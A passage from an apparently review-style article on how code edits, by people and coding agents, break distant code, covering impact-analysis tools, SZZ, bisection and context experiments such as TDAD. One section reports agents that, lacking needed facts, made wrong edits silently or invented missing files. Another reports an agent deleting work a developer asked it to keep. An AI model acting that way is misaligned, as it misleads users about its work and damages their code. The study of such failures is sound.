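| ATHENA | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

The F1 values are averages over commits, so readers can't calculate them from the other two columns. RIPPLE's average precision and recall would give an F1 of 31.7%, but it found no correct methods in 31 of the 100 commits, and each of those counts as zero. Removing the plan lowered F1 sharply, to 17.2%. Keeping every method that the model selected at least once raised recall to 51.3% but lowered precision to 17.5%. RIPPLE did much better at naming files than methods, with an F1 of 54.6% for files. Naming the right file may be enough for a coding agent, which can open the file and look for the method itself.

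Stengg and colleagues' later tool, katIA, also begins with static analysis. It lists the direct callers and callees of each changed method, along with similar links for classes and fields, then has a model remove wrong entries and add missing ones. On their 263 labelled commits from 22 projects, the list from static analysis alone had an F1 of 14.6%. A single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised this to 22.4%, and splitting the work among three agents, which gathered evidence, revised the list and formatted the answer, raised it to 29.1%. The three-agent version took about 11 seconds and cost less than one US cent per commit. Its F1 rose to 33.3% when the researchers compared only class and entity names, ignoring details such as parameter types. They rank this above RIPPLE's 25.0%, but the two tools were tested on different sets of commits, so the comparison is approximate.

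These three studies don't show what the best current agents can do, because none of them tested a model as strong as Claude Opus 5 or let a model search a local copy of the code and run its tests, as a coding agent does. RIPPLE used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For katIA, Stengg and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 Coder Plus and GPT-5.4 Mini, partly for their low price, and gave them no access to the repository. A stronger model that could search the code and run tests would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

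### What the datasets count as affected

All these scores depend on a list of right answers, which the researchers took from what developers changed. ATHENA's dataset, ALEXANDRIA, treats the methods in a bug-fixing commit as affected by one another, and the other studies use commits from the same collection. The convention is old, as Arnold and Bohner defined the actual impact set as whatever people modified while making the change. The lists therefore record what developers edited, which can be quite different from what the change affected.

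If a developer reverses the shop's order list and adjusts the order page but forgets the invoices, the commit contains only the list and the page. A tool's correct warning about the invoice program then counts as a false alarm. If the developer repairs the invoices a month later, that repair belongs to another commit. A dataset built from commits therefore leaves out side effects that developers failed to notice at the time.

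Omissions like this make precision look lower than it is when they cause correct predictions to be marked wrong, and they can make recall look either too low or too high. In the worked example, the tool made five predictions and two matched the four functions on the list, so measured precision was 0.40 and measured recall was 0.50. If one of the three false alarms was a real effect that the developers had overlooked, true precision and recall would both be 3/5, or 0.60. If the developers had instead overlooked two effects that the tool also missed, precision would stay at 0.40 and true recall would be 2/6, or 0.33. The second case seems likely to be common, since effects that developers overlook are often hard for tools to find too.

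Commits also contain edits that the seed did not cause. Developers often mix a bug fix with unrelated tidying, and Yan and colleagues avoided much of this by using commits that other researchers had separated by hand. Without that separation, 606 of their 4,405 tasks would have had wrong answers. Even a clean bug fix can correct the same mistake in two places that have no effect on each other. In one of Yadavally and Nguyen's examples, developers removed redundant clean-up code from two separate parsers. RIPPLE failed to find one edit from the other, and about half of its complete failures involved edits that shared a purpose in this way. Counting these as missed effects understates recall.

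The seed and impacted labels in katIA's dataset partly address this problem, but Stengg and colleagues found it hard to agree on them. On 100 commits that all three labelled, the changes that any two of them marked as impacted overlapped by 51% on average, equivalent to an F1 of roughly 0.68. They were sorting changes that a developer had already made, which should be easier than predicting them, so we shouldn't expect any tool to come close to 100% on these labels.

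Other choices in the datasets probably raise the scores. Stengg and colleagues excluded 117 of their 400 sampled commits because they lacked either a seed or an impacted change, so they never tested katIA on a change that affected nothing else, where any warning would be a false alarm. Yadavally and Nguyen chose as the seed whichever changed method had the most dependencies on the others, which favours tools that follow dependencies. RIPPLE's F1 fell to about 20% when a program picked the seed from the bug report alone, though a coding agent at least has a record of which lines it edited. The projects are also public, so the models' training data may include some of the fixes.

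Musco and colleagues used artificial changes instead of commits. They made about 17,000 small changes to ten Java programs, ran the tests after each one and treated the failing tests as the actual impact set. This measures real effects on behaviour, including ones that no developer would have thought to fix, but it misses effects that no test detects. The changes were also random faults, whereas an agent's edit usually makes sense locally.

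### Why no method is both exact and complete

Better data and stronger models can improve these scores, but no method can be perfect for every program. Yan and colleagues note that computing the full set of a program's dependencies is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always finish with the right answer. A short program shows why. Here `P` stands for any other program, which does not touch `x`:

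```
x = 1        (the edit changes this to x = 2)
run P
print x
```

If `P` runs forever, the last line never runs, so the edit affects what the program prints only if `P` finishes. A perfect impact analysis would therefore have to tell, for every `P`, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Any analysis that always gives an answer must therefore sometimes include unaffected code or leave out affected code.

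This limit contributes little to the tools' low F1 scores of 25% and 33%, which are mostly due to missing or misjudged information. An analysis can be exact for many individual programs, and seeing that the invoice program takes the last item of a list doesn't require solving Turing's problem. But the proof means designers have to choose which kind of error to accept in the difficult cases.

An over-inclusive estimate takes longer to check. Arnold and Bohner point out that an analysis gives little help if it reports that a change might affect the whole system. People also learn to ignore long lists of false alarms. An agent, though, can read a lot of code quickly. The Java projects in Yadavally and Nguyen's benchmark have about 3,100 methods on average, and RIPPLE shortlists about one in seven, or some 420. At 15 lines a method and ten tokens a line, the agent could read them all in about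 63,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window. Yadavally and Nguyen avoided giving their models so much at once because models use long inputs less reliably, so an agent could still miss the relevant line even when all the code fits in the window.

Omitting an affected part of the program from an estimate can do much more harm than including an unaffected one, because nothing distinguishes the omitted part from those that are unaffected. Musco and colleagues therefore call an estimate safe if it contains every affected part, even if it also contains others. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which suits a tool that suggests further edits to a busy programmer, but recall matters more for preventing side effects. On the same commits, simply following dependencies had a recall of 64.7%, compared with 36.3% for RIPPLE, although a reader would have to check about 13 methods for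 each one that was affected.

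## What regression-causing commits by people show

Impact analysis predicts what a change might break. Researchers study what past changes did break by starting from a repaired bug and looking for the commit that caused it. Open-source projects have decades of such repairs on record, most of them from before coding agents existed. Like agents with limited context, the programmers who caused these bugs had rarely read the whole program. The search for the responsible commit is least reliable when the cause and the damage are in different files, so findings from these records about distant damage are less certain.

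### Tracing a repair back to its cause

The usual method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who introduced it in 2005. It assumes that a bug came from the same lines that a developer later changed to repair it. Suppose the shop's history contains three commits:

```
A  March  invoices.py   adds      last = orders[-1]
B  June   orders.py     reverses  the list, newest order first
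C  July   invoices.py   replaces  orders[-1] with orders[0]
```

A customer reports a wrong invoice at the end of June, and SZZ looks for the cause in three steps:

1. It finds the repair. The message of commit C mentions the number of the bug report, so SZZ treats C as a bug-fixing commit.
2. It takes each line that C deleted or changed and looks up the last earlier commit that touched it, using a command called `git blame`. Here there is one such line, and it came from A.
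3. It discards candidates that somebody made after the bug report, since they normally can't have caused the bug. A dates from March, so it stays.

SZZ therefore identifies A as the cause, although the invoices were correct for three months until B broke them. The commit it identifies depends on which side of the broken dependency the developer repairs. If the developer had restored the old order in `orders.py`, SZZ would have traced that line to B.

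Since 2013, Linux kernel developers have labelled many of their bug fixes with the commit that caused the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used 76,046 of these pairs of fixes and causes to test six versions of SZZ, an algorithm that tries to trace a fix back to the commit that caused the bug. Each version had an F1 of around 0.50. More than 13% of the causing commits had no file in common with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, so each file needed a new unit conversion, and the developer missed one. A reviewer who read only the updated files would probably have seen nothing wrong.

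Another 17.47% of the repairs only added lines, which leaves SZZ with nothing to trace. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AgentSZZ* that, because of these two problems, methods based on `git blame` cannot find nearly a quarter of the kernel's causing commits.

The 13% figure is a poor estimate of how often edits cause distant harm. It leaves out cases where a developer broke a distant file and then repaired the damage by undoing the original edit, and it includes cases where the developer had read the other file and still made a mistake. Even so, causes and repairs are in different files often enough that a study relying on SZZ will miss many distant effects and wrongly identify some commits as causes.

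Coding agents are much better than basic SZZ at finding the commit that introduced a bug. Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, gave Claude Code the repository and the fix for each of 79 bugs in Java projects, without prescribing a method. Claude Code's F1 was 0.771, compared with 0.392 for basic SZZ. In 79.7% of runs it read through the commit history before inspecting individual commits, and it hardly ever used `git blame`.

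The agent disagreed with the developers' labels on 22 bugs in at least one run. Kondo and colleagues judged the agent wrong on six and the label wrong on seven, and found the other nine ambiguous or incomplete. In four of those nine, one commit introduced a fault that had no effect until a later commit changed how the program used the code. Tests passed just before the later commit and failed just after it. Commits A and B in the shop are related in the same way. Correcting the labels and removing the unclear cases raised the agent's F1 to 0.938, but that score no longer covers bugs of this kind.

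### Testing the versions in between

Bisection can find the cause without a repair. It needs a version that works, a later version that doesn't, and a test that tells them apart. Suppose the shop made 1,000 commits between the two versions. A developer runs an invoice test on the version halfway between them. If the test passes, the cause is in the later half, and if it fails, in the earlier half. Each run halves the number of commits that could be the cause, so ten runs are enough to find it.

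The search ends at B because the test passes just before B and fails just after it. This works even though B changed another file, so bisection suits distant harm better than SZZ does. However, somebody must first write a test for the broken behaviour, and the test must run on old versions and give a consistent result.

These conditions often don't hold in practice. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined Syzbot, which automatically searches for inputs that crash the Linux kernel. Syzbot confirms that an input still causes a crash, tries older releases until it finds one that doesn't crash, and then bisects the commits between that release and the next. Only a third of its results on 1,070 bugs were correct. More than 80% of the failures came from crashes that did not happen every time or from confusing one bug with another.

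A log that Gu and colleagues reproduce shows how such confusion could arise. Syzbot tested 17 versions in almost four hours. At first, every run crashed on a write to memory that the kernel had already released. At the commit Syzbot blamed, only one run crashed, with a different error, but Syzbot counted it as the same bug. Bisection should work better on a fault like the shop's, because the wrong invoice comes out the same way every time.

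### Bugs that no commit introduced

Sometimes no commit in the project's history introduced the bug. In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues studied 116 bugs in Nova, part of the OpenStack cloud software, and ElasticSearch, a search engine. For each bug, they imagined a perfect test that could run on any past version and took account of the project's requirements at the time. They then reasoned backwards to the first version that would have failed it.

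The researchers concluded that 21% of the bugs in Nova and 9% of those in ElasticSearch were not caused by any change to the project's own code. For example, ElasticSearch could download plugins from GitHub until GitHub changed its programming interface, about seven months after ElasticSearch's developers wrote the code. The repair changed lines that were correct when they were written, so SZZ would wrongly attribute the bug to whoever wrote them. When the researchers compared the results of four SZZ variants with their own findings, the variants had F-scores (the same measure as F1) between 0.44 and 0.77.

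The percentages are rough. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues were not developers of either project, they imagined their perfect tests rather than running them, and they could not classify another 12% of Nova's bugs and 15% of ElasticSearch's. But the cases show that a change in one project can break another in a way that neither the changed project's records nor the broken one's would reveal alone. Somebody at GitHub made a change that may have passed every test in their own repository, and ElasticSearch's developers saw the failure but had no commit in their history to explain it.

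### Developers who did not know the code

If seeing only part of the code leads to regressions, developers who know less about the code should cause more of them. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examines fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never touched the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

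The 27% sounds like evidence that unfamiliarity causes mistakes, but that depends on how many of all the repairs came from such newcomers. Suppose there were 1,000 repairs, of which 200 were incorrect, 54 of them (27%) by newcomers. The error rates then vary with the newcomers' share of the work:

| Newcomers' share of all repairs | Error rate of newcomers | Error rate of others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 16% |
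| 27% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 24% |

The newcomers were more error-prone only if they made fewer than 27% of all repairs. Even then, they might have been working on harder bugs. Concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several simultaneous activities, were the hardest of the common types to repair correctly, with 39% of repairs incorrect. A fair comparison would also have to match newcomers and others by type of bug.

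*An Empirical Study on Developer Related Factors Characterizing Fix-Inducing Commits* (Tufano, Bavota and colleagues, 2015) made a similar comparison, though without matched bugs, and its results suggest the opposite. The study used the SZZ algorithm to identify which commits in five Java projects to blame for later bugs. In all five projects, the developers behind the blamed commits had slightly more experience with the files than those behind the other commits. They also tended to make larger changes, which may explain the result. SZZ could add to the effect, since a larger commit has more lines that a later repair might change.

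Experience with a file can also go out of date. A developer who returns to it may not know about changes others have made since the developer last edited it, which Tufano and colleagues call interfering changes. In Ant, a tool for building Java programs, an average of 5.3 interfering changes preceded each blamed commit, compared with 2.7 for other commits. Blamed commits had more interfering changes in all five projects, but the effect was small in each. Busy files would also produce this pattern, because they get more edits and more bugs.

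Neither study directly measures whether a developer knows what else relies on a file. Having edited the file many times is weak evidence of that knowledge. A developer who reverses the shop's order list may have written every line of `orders.py` without ever opening the invoice program.

Bugs caused by refactoring are more direct evidence. A refactoring is supposed to change how code is organised without changing its behaviour, so any bug it causes is a side effect. In *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues checked 12,922 refactorings in three Java projects and found that about 15% probably led to a bug fix. The rate was much higher for some changes to class hierarchies, such as "pull up method", which moves a method from one class to a more general class, from which others may inherit it. If a developer in the shop moved a delivery estimate from `Courier`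 to the general class `Carrier`, `Post` could start showing courier delivery times without any edit to its own file.

The 15% is a loose figure, however. Bavota and colleagues counted a refactoring as inducing a bug fix if SZZ flagged any change to the same class between the same two releases, even if the refactoring itself was harmless. They warn that "inducing" a fix does not necessarily mean causing the bug. In version 1.7.0 of Ant, SZZ flagged changes in 9% of refactored classes and 3% of the others, but in most releases the difference was not significant. The inheritance example shows how such a refactoring could cause harm in distant code, but the study does not measure how often the broken code was outside the developer's view.

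### How far from the change tests fail

Google has much better data on where failures appear, because it keeps most of its code in one repository and records what each part needs to build. If a test needs package X, X needs package Y, and a developer changes a file that Y uses directly, the test is three steps from the file. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues analysed a month of results from early 2016, covering more than 500,000 commits and 5.5 million tests or groups of tests. After they removed tests that pass and fail at random, only 1.23% had switched between passing and failing.

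Some tests were up to 43 steps from a changed file, but tests more than ten steps away hardly ever broke. In a simulation, Google could have skipped all of these distant tests without missing a breakage. This might suggest that changes rarely do harm far away.

A limit of ten steps is useful for deciding which tests to run, but ten steps is a long way, and the limit is little help in deciding how much code to read before an edit. At Google, most of the tests that broke were five to ten steps from the nearest changed file. The faulty behaviour may have been closer to the change than the test that detected it, but it could easily have been in files the developer had not read. The shop's invoice program uses `orders.py` directly, so it is only one step from the edit, and the agent still never opened it.

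The data also include only harm that a test caught. A distant test is less likely to catch a fault because it usually exercises less of the changed code. Google's system chooses tests by following known dependencies, so it would not choose a test for the shop's sales report after a change to the order file's format. No dependency path connects the two programs, so the distance between them can't be measured, and even serious harm could be missing from the data.

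The results may also be biased in the other direction, because they come from tests run after developers had submitted their changes. Google runs the tests most relevant to a team before submission, so developers could already have fixed many nearby failures, which would make regressions look more distant than they generally are. Memon and colleagues caution that the ten-step limit may not hold at other companies, or even for other groups at Google.

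The same data support the idea that people lose track of one another's changes. Files that three or more developers had recently modified caused breakages significantly more often than files that two had modified. Files that two developers had modified caused them less often than files that only one had, perhaps because the two reviewed each other's work. Memon and colleagues suspect that communication breaks down in larger groups, but they did not test this explanation.

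The researchers compared files that developers had changed equally often, which matters because each edit is another chance to break something. Of the files modified 42 times during the month, 77% were in at least one commit at which a test broke or recovered. A constant chance of only about 3.4% per commit would produce the same percentage.

Google later deployed tools that automatically find the commit behind each failure, which let its engineers look for warning signs in individual commits. They examined features such as the distance between changed files and tests, and found many of them fairly predictive. A filter based on the words in a change's description and simple measures such as its number of lines flagged 98% of the harmful commits, but cleared only 30% of the safe ones.

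### Faults that need two changes

So far, one commit has caused each regression, at least in principle. Sometimes two changes are each correct and fail only when combined. Suppose one developer lets the shop's customers pay in dollars and stores the currency next to each price. On another branch, where all prices are still in euros, a colleague adds a page that sums the prices of a customer's orders. Both changes pass their tests. After both are merged, a customer with a €20 order and a $20 order appears to have spent €40.

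Neither developer could have found the conflict by reading more of their own branch, because it did not contain the other change. Bisection would identify whichever change was merged second as the cause. A test written for either change alone would also miss the fault, which appears only when a page adds up the payments of a customer who has paid in both currencies.

Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury argue in *Regression Tests to Expose Change Interaction Errors* that testing changes one at a time is inadequate for this reason. They call a fault a change interaction error if it appears only when the program executes all of a particular sequence of changed statements. The statements can come from separate commits, as in the shop, or from the same one. These errors can remain undiscovered even in widely used, well-tested programs such as GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic commands for tasks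 like listing and copying files.

*CoREBench*, a later collection by Böhme and Roychoudhury, contains 70 real regressions from Coreutils and three other command-line programs. They used bisection to find the commit that caused each regression, and supplied a test that passes before that commit, fails after it and passes again after the developers' fix. Change interaction errors consistently needed more substantial repairs than other regressions.

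Böhme and Roychoudhury found no correlation between the complexity of the change that introduced an error and the complexity of the change that fixed it. They suggest that a simple edit may trigger a fault that was already in the code, or that the fault may grow as the program around it changes. In either case, a one-line diff would be weak evidence that an edit is safe.

CoREBench includes only regressions that the researchers could reproduce with a test, and it leaves out some faults that depend on timing or the surrounding system. It covers four mature programs written in C. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) calls the collection outdated, since its bugs date from before 2017. CoREBench is good evidence that small edits can have complicated consequences, but it can't be used to estimate how common such edits are.

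### How long the harm stays hidden

Any count of regressions misses those that nobody has noticed yet. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs*, by Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, examined 20 Apache Software Foundation projects. It called a bug dormant if it was present in one version but nobody reported it until after the next version's release. In the median version, 33% of the bugs introduced were dormant. Of the files with no reported bug in a version, a median of 29.4% did contain one that was reported later.

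Dormant bugs mostly involved unusual cases or errors in the order of a program's steps, while other bugs were more often plain mistakes in a function. Fixes for dormant bugs changed a median of 19 lines, compared with 10 for other bugs, and typically came from developers with far more commits to the project. Dormant bugs took longer to notice, but once somebody reported one, developers fixed it faster, in a median of five days rather than eight.

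The true proportion of dormant bugs is probably higher than a third. Chen and colleagues dated each bug by the earliest affected version listed in its report, but the user who reported it may not have checked older versions. Their count also leaves out bugs that nobody has reported yet. However, a dormant bug can still be close to the edit that caused it, for example when the mistake is in a branch that the edited function rarely runs.

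How soon people notice harm that an edit causes elsewhere depends on who sees the result and how often. Customers would complain about the shop's reversed order list within days because they read their invoices, but the deleted ownership check could go unnoticed for years.

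## Whether the partial view is what causes the harm

The history of a project rarely shows what a programmer had read before making a change. A coding agent's log does, so researchers can test more directly whether missing information leads to damage. In the online shop the answer seems obvious, because the agent never opened the invoice program. But blaming the agent's partial view involves three separate claims:

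1. The agent saw only part of the program.
2. The harm turned on something the agent did not see.
3. The agent would have avoided the harm if it had seen it.

In most runs that break nothing, the agent also sees only part of the program, so a partial view alone explains little. In some cases the harm depended on something the agent hadn't seen, as in the shop, but the agent that crashed pytest had deleted a return value from a function it was editing. The hardest claim to test is that seeing more would have prevented the harm. An agent might open the invoice program, read `orders[-1]` and still reverse the list. To find out, researchers have to run the same task with and without the missing information.

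### Withholding facts from an agent

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* makes this comparison with artificial tasks. Each task links files in eight groups of three, and the files in a group must agree with a random value that the agent can find in only one place. The researchers removed some of these values, either by deleting the file that held the value or by replacing its contents with filler of the same length. Four tests depended on each value, which makes 32 in all:

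| Values withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed in the median run | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing value caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. Agents used available values equally reliably wherever they appeared, from right beside the edit to 128,000 characters away. Experiments with invented programming libraries had a similar result. None of 154 runs met any of the 12 requirements without a library's change log and source code, while 299 of 300 met at least nine with both in the prompt.

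So a missing fact can cause a failure, and supplying the fact can prevent it. But nobody can deduce a random value, whereas real code usually offers some clues. And the tests covered the requested work, not existing behaviour elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't measure how often missing facts cause side effects.

Some agents stop when they notice that a fact is missing. With all eight values withheld, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its runs. GPT-5 didn't report it in any of its eight runs and made wrong edits instead, and Claude Haiku invented the missing files in three of its eight. But an agent can only stop if there is a sign that something is missing. Nothing in `orders.py` refers to the invoice program, so even a very cautious agent would have had no reason to stop there.

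On real tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the link between reading and success disappeared. The researchers looked at the files connected by imports to an edited file and measured how many of them the agent had recently read. In 122 runs with several edits, this number predicted success no better than chance. The models may have remembered these popular projects from training, or imports may be a poor guide to what an agent needs to know.

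### Five ways to miss a dependency

The shop's agent never searched for the invoice program, which is the simplest way to miss a dependency. *CodeCompass* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the program's structure connected the necessary files but their wording did not. With ordinary tools, agents covered 76.2% of the necessary files. Ranking files by keywords raised this only to 78.2%, while a tool that follows dependencies raised it to 99.4%. A larger context window would help only if the agent or its harness filled it with the right files, and agents already leave most of the space unused.

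An agent can also read something and lose it later. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes an agent writing an extension for a program called Pi. The agent had worked out that the extension could intercept Pi's copy function, but the harness then compacted the conversation into a summary that left this out. Several runs that continued from the summary concluded that the interception was impossible. A larger context window delays or avoids compaction, so it should help most with this kind of failure.

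It is less clear how much harm such losses cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyzes 20,574 real sessions, classifies 4.30% of the causes of trouble as lost context, such as when an agent deletes something the developer had asked it to keep. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents violated 7 of 24 constraints that a summary had dropped and that came up again later, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had preserved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The loss is greatest when a new conversation begins. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same program, each in a fresh conversation. The previously passing tests that an agent broke usually belonged to its own earlier requests.

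Some dependencies are only partly visible in the code. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system to a new one missed a rule that prevented users from deleting certain codes. Some of these codes came from a variable that the program loaded from a database at startup. The agent could have seen in the source that the variable existed, but it would have had to query the database or run the program to find out what the variable contained.

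The reason for a design may not be written down anywhere. Suppose the shop waits 90 seconds before retrying a failed payment because its bank once complained by phone about faster retries. An agent asked to speed up the checkout cuts the wait to five seconds, and the bank blocks the shop. *PRAXIS* (2026) reports a case in which an agent lacked unwritten knowledge of this kind and confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Nothing it could observe suggested that it should investigate further. Other reasons are written down but hard to find. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) notes that developers often explain a design in scattered review comments, with the solution in one discussion and the reason for it in another.

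An agent can fail to use information even when it is in the context window. *ContextBench* (2026) found that agents often retrieved relevant code partway through a run but did not use it in their final reasoning. *ContextCov* (2026) examined the instruction file of Visual Studio Code. When the researchers asked an agent how it would handle typical tasks, it did not reliably mention or apply the relevant rules in the file. An agent may overlook such a rule or copy a pattern from nearby code that contradicts the rule.

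A larger context window cannot supply facts that are absent from the files, and it could make the last problem worse if it fills up with irrelevant code. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, adding unrelated documents that agents could skip did not reduce their success. But adding unrelated code to the files they had to edit reduced Claude Code's successes from two of three runs to one of six, and Codex's from two of three to two of six. With so few runs, these results can only suggest the direction of the effect.

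There is little clean evidence on the effect of window size itself. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two harnesses using the same model. One did better with a 43,008-token window, but results were close at 262,144 tokens, where hardly any task reached the limit. This fits the idea that a better harness matters mainly when space is short. However, the tests at the two window sizes ran at different times, so other changes could have affected the result.

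### TDAD's map from code to tests

Most experiments on how context affects coding agents measure only how many tasks the agents solve. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) also counted how many existing tests each patch broke. Their tool, also called TDAD, shows an agent which tests its edit might affect, much as Chianti does for a programmer.

TDAD reads a Python project and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which file contains a function or class, which functions call each other, which files import each other, which classes inherit from others, and which code a test exercises. To connect tests with code, TDAD relies largely on names, so it would link `test_orders.py` to `orders.py`. When a file changes, TDAD looks for connected tests and scores each one:

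```
score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence
```

Both numbers depend on the type of connection:

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| The test depends on the file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| The test reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

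Suppose a test in the shop calls `prepare_invoice`, which calls `list_orders`. The test reaches the edited function through a chain of calls, so its score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.658. This is in the middle of three bands, from 0.5 to 0.8. If a test has several connections, TDAD keeps the highest score, and by default it selects at most 50 tests. Alonso and colleagues set the numbers by judgement and later tuned them, so a score of 0.658 does not mean a 65.8% chance that the test will fail.

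The agent receives a text file that lists which test files belong to which source files. It also receives short instructions to fix the bug, search this file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that runs on consumer hardware, with a 32,000-token context window. In the baseline condition, the agent received an ordinary prompt. In the second, the prompt told it to write tests before code, but not which existing tests to check. The third added the test map to the test-first instructions.

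| | Baseline | Test-first instructions | Test map added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Share of patches breaking at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map appears to have prevented 72% of the baseline's test failures, but general advice about testing made things worse. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for code, and that agents following them attempted more ambitious changes. They conclude that telling an agent which tests to check is more useful than telling it how to work.

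### What the TDAD result depends on

The map barely reduced the number of harmful patches. In the baseline condition, 26 of 86 patches broke at least one test, compared with 25 of 74 with the map. The two conditions differed almost entirely in how many tests the worst patches broke.

Two tasks from Astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one, the baseline patch failed all 322 tests, while the patch made with the map failed 12. On the other, the baseline patch failed all 80 tests, while the agent with the map submitted no patch to test. On the other 98 tasks, the baseline patches broke 160 of 8,843 tests (1.81%), and the patches made with the map broke 143 of 8,214 (1.74%). Preventing 310 failures on one task is still worthwhile, but the experiment provides hardly any evidence that the map helped on the rest.

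The map may not explain the improvement even on the task with 322 tests. The agent broke four tests there with only the test-first instructions, and 12 with the map. A patch that fails every test may also have a basic fault, such as one that stops the program from loading. An agent could find that fault without a map by running almost any test.

The harm from test-first instructions is also concentrated in a few tasks. Three Django tasks account for 603 of the 799 failures, and the baseline agent submitted no patch on two of them. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and because so few tasks produced most of the failures, repeating the experiment could give quite different totals.

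They also report that no patch both solved its task and broke an existing test. If so, none of the damage came from an otherwise successful fix like the one in the shop. But this may just follow from the usual scoring, which counts a task as solved only if the patch passes the existing tests as well as the task's own.

Another problem with using TDAD as evidence about partial views is that the agent had a map of the tests connected to its edit, but also ran those tests and saw the results. It could have repaired a failure without knowing beforehand what the edited code's callers needed. An experiment could separate the effects of caller information and test feedback by giving one group of agents the callers' names without any tests, and another group the test results without the names.

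Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that feedback matters by itself. They told agents only that an external check had failed and gave them one chance to repair their work. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes, depending on the model, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test. The bare message contained no information about the code, although it may have prompted the agents to read more of it.

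Alonso and colleagues later tried TDAD on 25 tasks with a different small model. The agent solved eight tasks with the map and six without it, but neither version broke any tests, so the trial doesn't show whether the map reduces regressions. It is also unknown whether a map would help a much stronger model. An agent with a million-token window and enough time could run the whole test suite after each edit, so it would hardly need a list of the relevant tests.

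### Giving agents the structure of the program

TDAD lists tests, but a tool could instead show an agent the callers of a function. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, did this by adding comments to the source code. One of their examples looks like this:

```
# function _get_locale_dirs
# used by: fetch, lang_stats, update_catalogs
```

When a comment above a function lists its callers, an agent that opens the function sees them without searching. Such a comment above `list_orders` would have named the invoice program. In an earlier trial with 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues had instead offered the agent an optional tool for looking up calls, but the agent mostly kept using text search.

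They tested the comments with Codex and GPT-5.1-codex. The agent had to name the functions that needed changing, and a task counted as a success if its first five answers included all of them. Comments about calls, imports and inheritance raised the success rate from 83.2% to 85.4% on the smaller benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, and from 61.9% to 63.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Runs became slightly shorter, but the agent read about 10% more tokens. Adding data flow and configuration values improved the overall results little further, but it turned 15 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from failures into successes. In those tasks, a value passed through several parts of the program.

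To see whether this led to better repairs, Lin and colleagues took 80 tasks in which the comments had changed the agent's first five answers. They gave each set of answers to the same repair agent, which solved 48 tasks with the answers from the commented code and 38 with the others. A difference was most likely on these tasks. Across all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, ten extra repairs would be an improvement of only two percentage points.

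These results concern finding the code to fix. Lin and colleagues did not measure regressions, so the experiment does not show whether the comments also help agents find code that a fix might break. The improvement could be small because Codex was already good at locating bugs by searching for words in the request. Callers that the request does not mention are harder to find that way, so the comments might help more with side effects.

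*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) instead told the model where to edit and varied how much of the surrounding code it showed, using 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that required changes to several files. The model solved at least as many tasks with compressed versions of the code as with whole files, using about a third of the tokens or fewer. So more text from the right files did not help once the model knew where to edit. As in Lin and colleagues' study, however, the locations were the places the developers had changed, not the places a patch might break.

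### Project instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md are another way to supply missing knowledge. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* compared runs with no file, with the full file in the prompt and with a set of wiki pages the agent could consult. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its attempts without a file and 55.6% with either the full file or the wiki. Codex solved 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the wiki. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. According to a summary in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), *Evaluating AGENTS.md* had also found no significant improvement in solved tasks, while costs rose by over 20%.

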